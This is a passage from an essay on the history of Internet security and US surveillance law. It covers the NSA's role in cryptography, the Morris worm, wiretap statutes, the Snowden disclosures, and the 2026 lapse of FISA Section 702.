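The Washington Post's 2015 series *Net of Insecurity*, by Craig Timberg, described a more active role for the NSA. According to a summary of the series quoted in Sjouwerman (2019), *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, Cerf and Kahn tried to build encryption directly into TCP/IP and met obstacles "including resistance from the US National Security Agency". Sjouwerman, who runs a security-training company, suspected that Cerf was lightly rewriting history. In the interviews above, Cerf describes secrecy and a joint project, and does not accuse the agency of stopping him. Both accounts may be right. The NSA withheld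 the equipment from a public network by keeping it classified, whether or not anyone there also argued against encrypting TCP/IP.

### Weighing the explanations

Trust among the first users partly explains the lack of encryption. Cerf wrote in Quartz that the designers did not envision people using the network for theft and fraud, and he described them to AARP, the American association for older people, as "a homogenous bunch of geeks" who only wanted it to work. But Cerf was helping the NSA to encrypt packets, so he knew about eavesdropping. Trust explains the weak checks on identity better than it explains the lack of encryption. It also became a weaker explanation over time, because ARPA handed the ARPANET to the Defense Communications Agency in July 1975 and, in Cerf and Aboba's account, military security concerns became more critical at about that time.

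The state of cryptography explains more, at least until 1977. Cerf's group, with the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman, built an experimental packet encryptor. Because packets could arrive out of order, each one had to carry a marker showing its place in the stream of key material. That problem was manageable, but key delivery was, in Cerf's word, "a nightmare". Under older methods, both ends of a conversation need the same secret key, and someone has to carry it to them by hand. If any of *n* computers may talk privately to any other, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys between them, or 499,500 for a thousand computers. Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer who had set out to secure all the telephones in North America, was thinking of 100 million devices, which would need about five quadrillion keys.

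Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a solution in 1976. Their method lets two people agree on a secret while an eavesdropper hears everything they say. For example, they might openly choose the numbers 23 and 5. The first person secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the power of 6, divides by 23 and announces the remainder, which is 8. The second secretly picks 15, does the same and announces 19. The first then raises 19 to the power of 6, and the second raises 8 to the power of 15. Each divides the result by 23 and gets a remainder of 2, which is their shared key, though neither of them ever sent it. With numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer recover the secret in any useful time.

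However, this exchange does not show who is at the other end. An impostor in the middle can agree on a separate key with each side and pass messages between them, reading everything. To prevent this, somebody trustworthy has to vouch for which public number belongs to whom. Loren Kohnfelder, an MIT student, proposed signed certificates for this purpose in 1978, but no organisation issued them to the public until the 1990s.

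Scientific American described RSA, the first practical public-key cipher, to a large public in August 1977, more than five years before ARPA switched to the Internet protocols. These dates don't support Pössel's suggestion that public-key cryptography narrowly missed the Internet because the protocols settled in 1978 and RSA came out "just a tad later", though he added that he had not traced the details. The technology was still immature. RSA's inventors estimated that a fast computer would need a few seconds to encrypt a 200-digit message, a long delay for anyone typing commands at a terminal. But from about 1978 the designers had a choice about encryption, and urgency better explains why they left it out.

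Secrecy had shaped that choice from the start. Diffie told Feldman that in 1972 Larry Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, went to the NSA to propose joint work on network security. Howard Rosenblum, the NSA's head of research, would only do classified research, which Roberts's office did not want to fund. Diffie was not at the meeting and told the story half a century later, so some details may be wrong. Roberts then raised security with the researchers he funded, including John McCarthy of Stanford, who took the idea back to the laboratory where Diffie worked. By insisting on secrecy, the NSA may have helped to start the public research that it later tried to contain.

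The evidence suggests that the designers deliberately postponed encryption. Until about 1977, the usable encryption equipment was secret and the problem of distributing keys was unsolved. After that, adding encryption would have delayed the launch, and nobody who could fund it was asking for it. The armed forces had their own classified encryption machines, and businesses had little on the network to steal.

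### Disputes over publishing and exporting cryptography

The NSA's resistance to public cryptography is much better documented than its part in TCP/IP. In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers, warning that the institute and its authors might be breaking laws on arms exports, atomic secrets and classified information. Reporters at Science magazine found that Meyer worked for the NSA. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that Hellman asked the university's lawyer whether he could safely speak at a symposium that October. The lawyer thought publication was legal, but said that if a court disagreed, Stanford could not pay Hellman's fine or go to jail for him. Two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had planned to present their own papers. After talking to their families,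 they stood on the stage while Hellman, who had tenure, presented the papers for them.

Nobody prosecuted them. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who had become the NSA's director on the day Meyer wrote, visited researchers in California and learned that they wanted to protect commercial computers, a problem the agency had not considered. He still worried that foreign governments would adopt codes the NSA could not break. He sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but it had no support in Congress or the Carter administration. He then set up a voluntary system, which lasted about a decade, in which researchers sent papers to the NSA before publication.

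Funding and standards gave the agency more leverage. The NSA already reviewed relevant grant applications to the National Science Foundation. It approved one from Ron Rivest, an inventor of RSA, because the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat", according to an internal NSA history. The NSA also influenced the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher that IBM designed and the government adopted for commercial use in 1977. IBM had planned on a 64-bit key, the NSA asked for 48 bits, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the final version took 1/256 as much work to search as IBM's original. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

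Export controls did the most direct damage to ordinary users. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. In the mid-1990s Netscape, the leading maker of web browsers, offered 128-bit keys to American customers and weaker 40-bit keys to foreign ones. Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in August 1995, using about 120 workstations over eight days. The rules also cost American firms sales. Gizmodo's *The NSA Hated Civilian Encrypted Data Way Back in the 1970s* describes competitors in Israel and Taiwan taking large shares of the market. The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

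The officials had a serious reason for this, since reading foreign messages was the NSA's job and had been very important in the Second World War. The agency was also divided, and from the late 1990s its protective branch quietly helped secure private networks (Landau, 2014, *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure*). But this case clearly fits the explanation that an influential party wanted an opening kept, because an indifferent agency would have had no reason to ask IBM for a shorter key.

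Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that after strong encryption became available, "there was no demand" for it outside governments. So the controls cannot be the whole reason civilian traffic stayed readable. Inman also said he would now want to know how quickly researchers could get such protection into use.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one Internet computer to the next. It used a debugging feature that administrators had left on in a common mail program, and an error in another program that accepted more text than it had room for. It also guessed weak passwords and exploited lists of machines whose users could log in to one another's computers without a password. Morris had written it to check whether a machine already had a copy, but because administrators might fake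 the answer, he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until the machines could do nothing else.

The worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the network, but this figure is rough because it began as a guess that the worm had reached a tenth of them. The General Accounting Office estimated the damage at between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, and programmers at Berkeley and MIT worked out fixes within a day or two. DARPA soon paid for an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1990 a court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

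The worm took down perhaps a tenth of the network overnight, but encrypting TCP/IP would have done little to stop it, since an encrypted connection would still have delivered it to the same faulty mail program. Better proof of identity might have limited its use of the trusted-machine lists, though it often travelled under the names of real users. An administrator could also repair the mail program in an afternoon, while new protocols would have needed thousands of sites to change together. And because the student behind the worm had not wanted to steal anything, it was easy to treat the episode as one young man's misconduct rather than a warning about organised crime or espionage.

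Morris had already found a flaw closer to the protocols themselves. In 1985, while at Bell Labs, he published a paper showing how an attacker could guess the numbers that one version of TCP used to start a connection, and so impersonate a trusted computer. The paper was a better argument for redesign than the worm, though the worm attracted far more attention.

### Whether encryption would have stopped the network's growth

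Several of the people involved think that compulsory security would have stopped the network from growing. Cerf doubted that it would have gained "much traction". Tim Berners-Lee made a similar argument about the web, which he invented in 1989. *Sir Tim Berners-Lee defends decision not to bake security into www* (2014) quotes him as saying that it "might not have taken off if it had been too difficult". Diffie, who had more reason than most to want encryption everywhere, told Feldman it was "incredibly lucky" that the designers lacked the means to build a secure network. He argued that a network with the power to keep people out would have become a military command system and excluded start-ups too.

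Secrecy and export law strengthen their case. University College London, Stanford, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman were the first three places to build the protocols, and they could not have shared a version containing controlled cryptography as freely. Cerf also told O'Neill that Xerox had a rival set of protocols running before TCP. He thought "we might all be using" it if Xerox had not kept it secret.

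During the 1980s the NSA and its contractors designed the Secure Data Network System to protect a rival family of protocols, which governments and telephone companies favoured but which lost to TCP/IP. In Warner and Rutkowski's *The Untold History of the First Cyber Moonshot*, Anthony Rutkowski, an engineer and lawyer who worked on the losing side, blames politics and lobbying, but he also concedes that agencies gave up security for the "convenience, speed, cheapness, and reachability" of TCP/IP. His account is suggestive at best, because the rival protocols were also late and complicated, and might well have lost even with no security built in.

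The counterargument is that encryption could have been optional. The designers could have published one standard way of encrypting a connection and left sites free to ignore it. That would have taken work, and a usable system of certificates was still missing, but it need not have locked any student out. Without a standard, the makers of each application had to devise their own protection, and many went without. But if there was no demand for encryption, as Inman found, most people would have left an optional feature switched off, and only a default setting would have protected them.

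Cerf's claim that security could be added later has held up fairly well for the contents of messages. Encryption can be added to the programs at each end of a connection, and it spread across most of the web after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 without halting the web's growth. By then, though, encryption was easier to use because computers were thousands of times faster and software handled the keys.

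Changing the Internet's core is much harder. Engineers began work on a new version of IP in the mid-1990s because the old one was running out of addresses. The new version formally launched in 2012, but by early 2019 only about a quarter of Google's users had it, even though everyone agreed on the problem and no intelligence agency obstructed the change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), cites the Internet's foundation as evidence that early choices create lasting path dependence. This path dependence is strongest in the parts every router relies on, including the readable addresses that expose metadata even when users encrypt the contents.

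## Wiretapping law, the Snowden disclosures and Section 702

Because little Internet traffic was encrypted, Americans relied mainly on law to stop their government from reading their messages. That law had developed around the telephone. Officials would adopt a new surveillance method, and years would pass before a court objected or the public found out. The rule that followed usually suited that method better than the next one.

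### From Olmstead to the 1978 Act

During Prohibition, federal agents listened for months to the telephones of Roy Olmstead, a former Seattle policeman who ran a large bootlegging business. They tapped the lines in the streets and in the basement of an office building, so they never had to enter a suspect's home. In 1928, when the telephone was 52 years old, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The majority reasoned that the agents had not trespassed or taken any physical object. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, predicted that the government would one day find ways to show a jury someone's private documents "without removing papers from secret drawers".

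Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote for the majority that Congress could protect telephone calls by statute. In 1934 Congress made it an offence to intercept a message and divulge it. The Justice Department read this as banning only the two acts together, so agents could keep tapping as long as nobody outside the government learned what they heard.

The Court reversed its position 39 years later, in the 1967 case of Charles Katz, a gambler whose calls the FBI had recorded with a microphone on the outside of a Los Angeles telephone booth. By seven votes to one, it abandoned the trespass test and held that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Six months later, in June 1968, Congress passed the federal wiretap statute, which still governs wiretaps in criminal investigations. Police must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone is committing a crime on the statute's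 list, and explain why ordinary methods have failed or would be too dangerous. An order lasts at most 30 days, and the target normally gets notice afterwards.

Neither Katz nor the statute settled what a president could do in the name of national security. In 1972 the Court required warrants for surveillance of domestic groups, but it declined to rule on foreign powers and their agents. The intelligence agencies had been using this gap. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho found that three telegraph companies had been giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams since 1945, without warrants. In the later years NSA analysts selected about 150,000 messages a month. The FBI had tapped Martin Luther King's telephones. The committee found that agencies had watched Americans for their political views without a genuine security concern, according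 to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Church said on television that if a government ever turned the NSA's equipment on the public, "no American would have any privacy left".

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in October 1978, 33 years after the telegram collection began but only three years after the committee exposed it. The Act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side. To listen to someone inside the United States, the government must show this court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

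### A telephone network built for tapping

By the early 1990s the FBI worried that new equipment would defeat lawful wiretaps. Agents with a warrant had traditionally clipped a wire to the suspect's line. But digital exchanges carried many calls together, and call forwarding could send a call elsewhere before it reached the tapped wire. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 therefore required telephone companies to build their networks so that they could isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the government. Congress authorised $500 million to help them adapt older equipment. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the requirement to broadband providers and to Internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

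So wiretap access became a legal requirement of network design, which encryption had never been. The FBI had a fair case, since a judge's order is useless if the company cannot carry it out. But a function that silently copies a customer's calls will work for anyone who gains control of it. In 2000 the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes Internet standards, refused to design wiretapping into its protocols, partly because the added complexity would make them less secure. Four years later, intruders in Greece switched on the interception software in Vodafone's exchanges and tapped more than 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

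In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese state-backed hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had reached the systems that American carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some of the information that carriers had gathered under court orders. Chinese intelligence could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. By the end of the year the White House counted nine victim companies.

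Once the hackers were inside, the interception systems that Congress had required through CALEA 30 years earlier gave them a better target, but it would be too strong to say that the Act caused the intrusion. Investigators have pointed to stolen passwords and unpatched routers as the way in, and the hackers could have taken call records from a network with no interception function. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the Act already obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. A new majority withdrew the ruling that November.

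This is a clear case of an influential party wanting a way into carriers' networks and getting it openly, through legislation. The carriers and their customers bore most of the risk.

### How Section 702 works

Congress had written the 1978 Act around the technology of its day and intended to leave foreigners abroad outside its scope. But by the 2000s, many foreign targets were using Internet services based in the United States (House Intelligence Committee, 2023). If two men in Pakistan emailed each other through a server in California, the government could need a court order to collect messages that it might have collected overseas without one.

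After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush had the NSA intercept communications between the United States and other countries when it suspected one party of terrorist links. He did so without waiting for Congress to change the law or seeking approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. The administration then asked the court for approval, and in January 2007 the court approved the programme as a whole. That May, according to the Congressional Research Service, the court insisted on judging each target itself. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap". Congress passed a six-month stopgap law in August 2007, then a law in July 2008 that created Section 702 and shielded telephone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help.

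Section 702 let the government get permission once a year for a system of surveillance, instead of for each target. The authority lapsed in June 2026, but its rules still govern the collection that continues. Suppose the NSA believes that a man in Istanbul is buying parts for another country's missile programme, and that he uses an American email service.

1. Once a year, the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence ask the court to approve a certification. It describes the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information on weapons proliferation, and the procedures for choosing targets and handling the results. It doesn't name the man.
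2. An analyst records in writing why the man is probably foreign, probably abroad and likely to have or receive intelligence of an approved kind. The analyst then "tasks" his email address, which marks it for collection.
3. The government orders the email company to hand over his messages. No judge has reviewed the decision to choose him.
4. The messages go into databases, and the NSA can pass some of them to the CIA, the FBI or the National Counterterrorism Center.

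Section 702 forbids the government to target anyone inside the United States or any US person, meaning a citizen, permanent resident or American company. But if a foreign target's cousin in Chicago writes to him, the government can collect her messages too. This is called incidental collection, and nobody has published a figure for how many Americans it affects. The number of targets gives some idea of the scale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023.

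Months later, an FBI agent might search the Bureau's database for the cousin's email address. This search, called a query, collects nothing new, and ODNI calls it a basic step in reviewing data the government already holds. The cousin would probably see it differently, because the agent can now read her emails without having shown a judge any reason to suspect her.

| What the government wants to do | What it needs |
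|---|---|
| Collect a foreigner's messages abroad, from an American company | The court's yearly approval of the system |
| Collect the messages of anyone inside the United States, for intelligence | In most cases, an individual court order based on probable cause |
| Search Section 702 data for an American's messages, for intelligence | A reasonable likelihood of finding intelligence; at the FBI, also a written reason and approval from a supervisor or attorney |
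| Search the same data only for evidence of an American's crime | The FBI may not, except to find material for a court case or to avert a threat to life |

The FBI holds only the collected messages of targets relevant to its open national security investigations. These targets made up about 3 per cent of all targets in 2025, or some 10,600.

### What Snowden disclosed

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. On 5 June the Guardian published a court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. The records contained metadata, such as the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not the conversations themselves. The NSA had begun collecting such records in 2001. From 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records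 "relevant" to an investigation. The secret court had accepted that everyone's records were relevant because a few of them would be relevant.

An analyst could start with one suspicious phone number and look three steps out, to its contacts, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. If each person calls 100 others, with no overlap, the search covers about a million people.

Two other disclosures concerned Section 702. Under PRISM, the NSA obtained messages from nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Under "upstream" collection, it took them from the Internet's main cables with the help of telephone companies. Snowden's documents also described operations outside Section 702, such as British interception of transatlantic cables and the tapping of links between Google's data centres. These revelations gave companies a strong reason to encrypt more of their traffic.

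The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, judged Section 702 much more favourably than Section 215. In January 2014 it found, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not provide a sound legal basis for the telephone programme. The board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The closest the programme came to a success was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. In May 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the programme exceeded the statute. The board reported in July 2014 that the Section 702 programme was valuable and its core lawful, though the searches for Americans' messages were among the features that brought it "close to the line of constitutional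 reasonableness".

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended bulk collection under Section 215. Telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the court's approval to search them for a specific term, such as a phone number. It could trace contacts no more than two steps from that term. The Act also allowed the court to hear from independent lawyers and required the government to publish the court's important opinions or summaries of them. It left Section 702 largely unchanged.

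Under the narrower telephone programme, the NSA still collected more than 150 million records in 2016. In 2018 it deleted three years' worth of records because companies had sent it data it had no right to hold, and it shut the programme down early in 2019. The board later put the programme's cost at $100 million and found that it had led to one significant investigation.

Comparing the dates of these episodes shows where most of the delay came from.

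| Practice | Began | Became public | New law | Time hidden | From disclosure to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying international telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | 1978 | 30 years | 3 years |
| Interception without court orders after 11 September | 2001 | 2005 | 2008 | 4 years | Under 3 years |
| Bulk collection of telephone records | 2001 | 2013 | 2015 | 12 years | 2 years |

Congress acted fairly quickly once it had documents, so secrecy explains the delay here better than the pacing problem does. USA Today had described the telephone programme in 2006, but the government would not confirm it and some companies denied taking part. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who knew about the programme from classified briefings, warned colleagues that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not say why. Secrecy also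 blocked challenges in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that anyone had intercepted their messages. Four months later, the Verizon order gave the company's customers the proof they needed to challenge the telephone programme.

However, not every law that followed a scandal restrained surveillance. The 2008 law legalised much of what the Bush programme had done, under a court's supervision.

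### How often the FBI searches for Americans

The government first published the FBI's figures when it reported those for 2021. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* for 2022 recalculated the figures for earlier years, counting each term once no matter how often agents searched for it.

| Year to 30 November | Search terms about Americans used by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
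| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2021 peak is partly a result of how searches are counted. About 1.9 million of that year's searches came from one investigation into foreign hackers, for which the FBI looked up possible victims in large batches. If one term in a batch concerns an American, the FBI's system counts every term in the batch. Even without those searches, the 2021 total is more than a million, so the later fall is real.

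Much of the fall came from a small technical change. Until mid-2021, agents who searched several FBI databases at once also searched the Section 702 data unless they opted out, and some did not realise they were searching it. The FBI then required agents to opt in, and to get an attorney's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. These changes came almost three years before Congress rewrote the rules in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024.

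*FBI Section 702 query violations* reports that the FBI ran more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules between 2020 and early 2022, including searches for racial-justice protesters, participants in the Capitol attack and donors to a congressional campaign. The court called the violations "persistent and widespread". The public learned of most of this in 2023, when the government released the court's opinions.

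An earlier safeguard, introduced in 2018, had barely worked. It required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases. ODNI reports that the FBI obtained no such orders in the two years to November 2022, although reviewers found six occasions when it should have. The 2024 Act replaced this rule with a general ban on searches purely for evidence of a crime. It also required training, written reasons, prior approval and an audit of every FBI search about an American. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a compliance rate of 98.9 per cent for the searches the Justice Department reviewed. At the 2025 volume, that rate would mean about 80 improper searches a year.

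The low recent totals call for caution for two reasons. Goitein (2026), testifying for the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil-liberties group, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number might be much higher. The debate also focuses on the FBI, but the CIA, NSA and National Counterterrorism Center together reported using 7,724 terms about Americans to search message contents in 2025, slightly more than the FBI's total.

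### Whether a search should need a warrant

In defence of the programme, the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. In a fact sheet, House Intelligence Committee Democrats say that Americans' messages enter the system only when one of some 350,000 foreign targets talks to or about them. They credit the 2024 Act with more than 50 reforms. Officials also argue that searches are most useful early, when an agent has a lead but no probable cause, and that some searches protect the person whose name is searched. In 2025 the FBI counted 786 search terms used mainly to protect someone and 3,934 that concerned a target or subject of an investigation.

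The briefing figure is better evidence for collecting communications than for searching them without a warrant. Requiring a warrant for these searches would not change the interception of foreigners, and the government has published no comparable figure for how much intelligence comes from searching for Americans.

The legal dispute is whether a query is a new search under the Fourth Amendment. *Section 702*, by the think tank CSIS, argues that it is not, because the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully owns. It notes that the surveillance court has held this four times, and compares a query to the FBI getting a suspect's tax returns from the Internal Revenue Service. But federal law generally requires investigators in non-tax cases to get a judge's order before they can see a suspect's returns, which weakens the comparison.

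Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man, pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists after the government had intercepted his emails with foreigners under Section 702. In February 2025 a trial judge disagreed with the government and ruled that agents should have had a warrant to search for his messages, but she let the evidence stand because the agents had acted in good faith. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes this as the first such ruling. The case was on appeal in March 2026.

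Civil-liberties groups think Section 702 has become a way around the warrant the FBI would need to read an American's email directly. Goitein called that contrary to the law's original purpose, and objected that the 2024 Act had also widened the range of companies the government can compel to help. They now include most service providers with access to equipment that may carry or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. A rule limiting searches could be fairly narrow. For example, a 2024 Senate bill would have let agents run a search without a court order and required one only to read the messages it found.

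Even the reformers' version would protect only Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that the government could still search for everyone else without a warrant, including the many people abroad who use American email and cloud services.

### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 Act extended Section 702 only until 20 April 2026. Congress then extended it by ten days, and again by six weeks, to 12 June. The House passed the second extension by 261 votes to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

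Renewal stalled because some Republicans wanted changes to the law and because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official with no intelligence background, as acting Director of National Intelligence. On 5 June a procedural vote failed in the Senate, where seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Wyden blocked two attempts to pass short extensions without a recorded vote. On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 votes to 218. The extension needed a two-thirds majority because leaders had used a fast-track procedure, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (2026).

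Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had long defended the programme, but he said that giving Pulte access to it was "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old" (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). His remark conceded a good deal to the critics because it implied that the 2024 safeguards depended on who was in charge.

The authority expired at the end of 12 June, but collection continued because the court had approved new certifications in March and the 2008 law lets existing orders run until they expire. Beforehand, Himes had noted that no court had tested this arrangement, and Rick Crawford, the chairman of his committee, had feared that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) answers most of these doubts. Orders to companies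 remain binding, the protection from lawsuits continues, and the court can still hold a company in contempt. The court read similar wording the same way when a stopgap law expired in 2008.

By the Brennan Center's calculation, the lapse therefore moved the practical deadline to 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target whose messages it collected inside the United States. In 2025 the court issued 278 individual orders covering about 606 targets, while Section 702 covered nearly 350,000. Many of the Section 702 targets would not qualify for individual orders, because having useful information does not make someone the agent of a foreign power.

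The repeal also removed some protection for Americans. Section 704, which expired with the rest, required the government to get a court order before targeting an American abroad in circumstances where it would need a warrant at home. Once existing orders run out, the main remaining limit on such surveillance is a requirement that the attorney general approve it. That requirement comes from an executive order, which a president can rewrite.

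In November the Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, now wanted renewal before that Congress met. Wyden wanted a warrant rule first and said he had never felt so close to real reform. The Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress that delay put lives at risk.

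Renewal was most likely to be attached to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. On 12 November, *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) announced a letter opposing this plan from Demand Progress and 26 other groups. They argued that members should debate reforms openly and vote on each one. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expected the new Democratic majority to be more willing to amend the law. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and renewal was still pending on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

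### What a sunset clause can force

A sunset clause ends a legal power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Normally, people who want to limit an established power have to assemble a majority, while its defenders need only block them. With a sunset clause, the defenders have to assemble the majority, because the power ends if the legislature does nothing. Sunset clauses are therefore one of the few devices that directly counter the entrenchment Collingridge described.

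Section 702 has had a sunset clause from the start, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has generally amended the law when renewing it, though the extent of the changes has varied widely. In December 2012 Congress extended it for five years with no real changes, and the Senate voted down a proposal to make the agencies report on the law's effect on Americans' privacy. Snowden's documents appeared six months later. The renewal of January 2018, the first after the disclosures, added the court-order rule that the FBI then never used. In April 2024, a year after the worst findings about FBI searches became public, Congress made dozens of changes, but an amendment requiring a warrant failed in the House in a 212-212 tie. A deadline makes Congress vote, but members need evidence to know what to change, and in 2012 most of the evidence was secret.

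Section 215 is a better example of how an expiry date can help reformers. Its expiry date in June 2015 gave them leverage for the USA FREEDOM Act, after the Senate failed to agree on a simple extension and the power lapsed for about a day. The power expired again in March 2020, when there was less to defend because the NSA had already abandoned the telephone programme. Congress has never restored it, although investigations already under way could continue to use it.

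The drawbacks of a hard deadline were plain in 2026, when members of Congress spent the spring passing extensions of ten days and six weeks, and the debate over warrants became mixed up with one over Pulte. A hard deadline also helps anyone who can attach a renewal to a bill that members are unwilling to defeat. Congress had done this in December 2023, when it used the defence bill to extend Section 702 into the following April.

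The rule that lets existing orders continue after the law expires has softened these problems. Before June, supporters of a quick renewal could argue that any lapse might cut off the agencies' collection overnight. When the lapse came, collection continued, and Congress had nine months to debate warrants with much less urgency. Future sunset clauses could copy this rule, while also keeping protections such as Section 704 in force when the powers expire and requiring agencies to publish their figures and the court's main opinions well before the vote. In 2026 the chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the court's March ruling to be released within 15 days. Seven weeks later, after the authority had expired, the government had apparently not published it.

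## Encrypting the Internet after 2013

Surveillance law limits one government at a time, and American law mostly protects Americans, whereas encryption works against anyone who copies traffic in transit, whatever their nationality or legal authority. By 2013 the technology for encrypting web traffic was almost 20 years old. In the mid-1990s Netscape added HTTPS, an encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, HTTP, so that shoppers could safely send credit-card numbers. Banks and shops adopted it, and Google turned it on for all Gmail users in January 2010, but most other sites did not use it. After Snowden's disclosures, the main task was to get millions of site owners to switch it on.

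### From refusing wiretaps to resisting surveillance

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) had last argued at length about surveillance in 1999. Some members were writing a standard for Internet telephony and asked whether it should include wiretapping functions, as telephone equipment did. The IETF's leaders opened a mailing list, and close to 500 people joined. In the message that opened the debate, the leaders raised the best argument for including the functions, which was that if they had to exist, the IETF could perhaps make them more secure and ensure a reliable audit trail. At a meeting in Washington, many speakers opposed the idea and very few strongly supported it, though a sizeable part of the audience abstained.

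*IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (IETF, 2000) explained why the IETF refused to consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards. It argued that wiretapping functions would weaken security even when nobody was using them. It also argued that an international body was the wrong place to satisfy wiretapping laws, which differ between countries. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was wrong, because its members disagreed and a protocol cannot detect whether a tap is moral.

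The refusal left manufacturers to design interception themselves. Cisco, which makes routers, published its own design, with a note from the IETF's leaders pointing readers to the 2000 policy. That policy defined wiretapping as deliberately targeted, so "random monitoring of a large population" did not count unless somebody then filtered the results for particular people. In 2000 the engineers were mostly thinking about wiretaps on individual suspects.

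*Ten Years After* (Farrell et al., 2023) collects four participants' essays on what changed. Engineers had foreseen the method of surveillance but underestimated its scale. Farzaneh Badii, a specialist in human rights and the Internet, writes that many engineers had believed habitual mass surveillance was too expensive to be practical. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who flew to Rio de Janeiro in 2013 to help journalists interpret Snowden's documents, recalls that security experts had long assumed the NSA was doing such things but "never really sat down and figured out the details".

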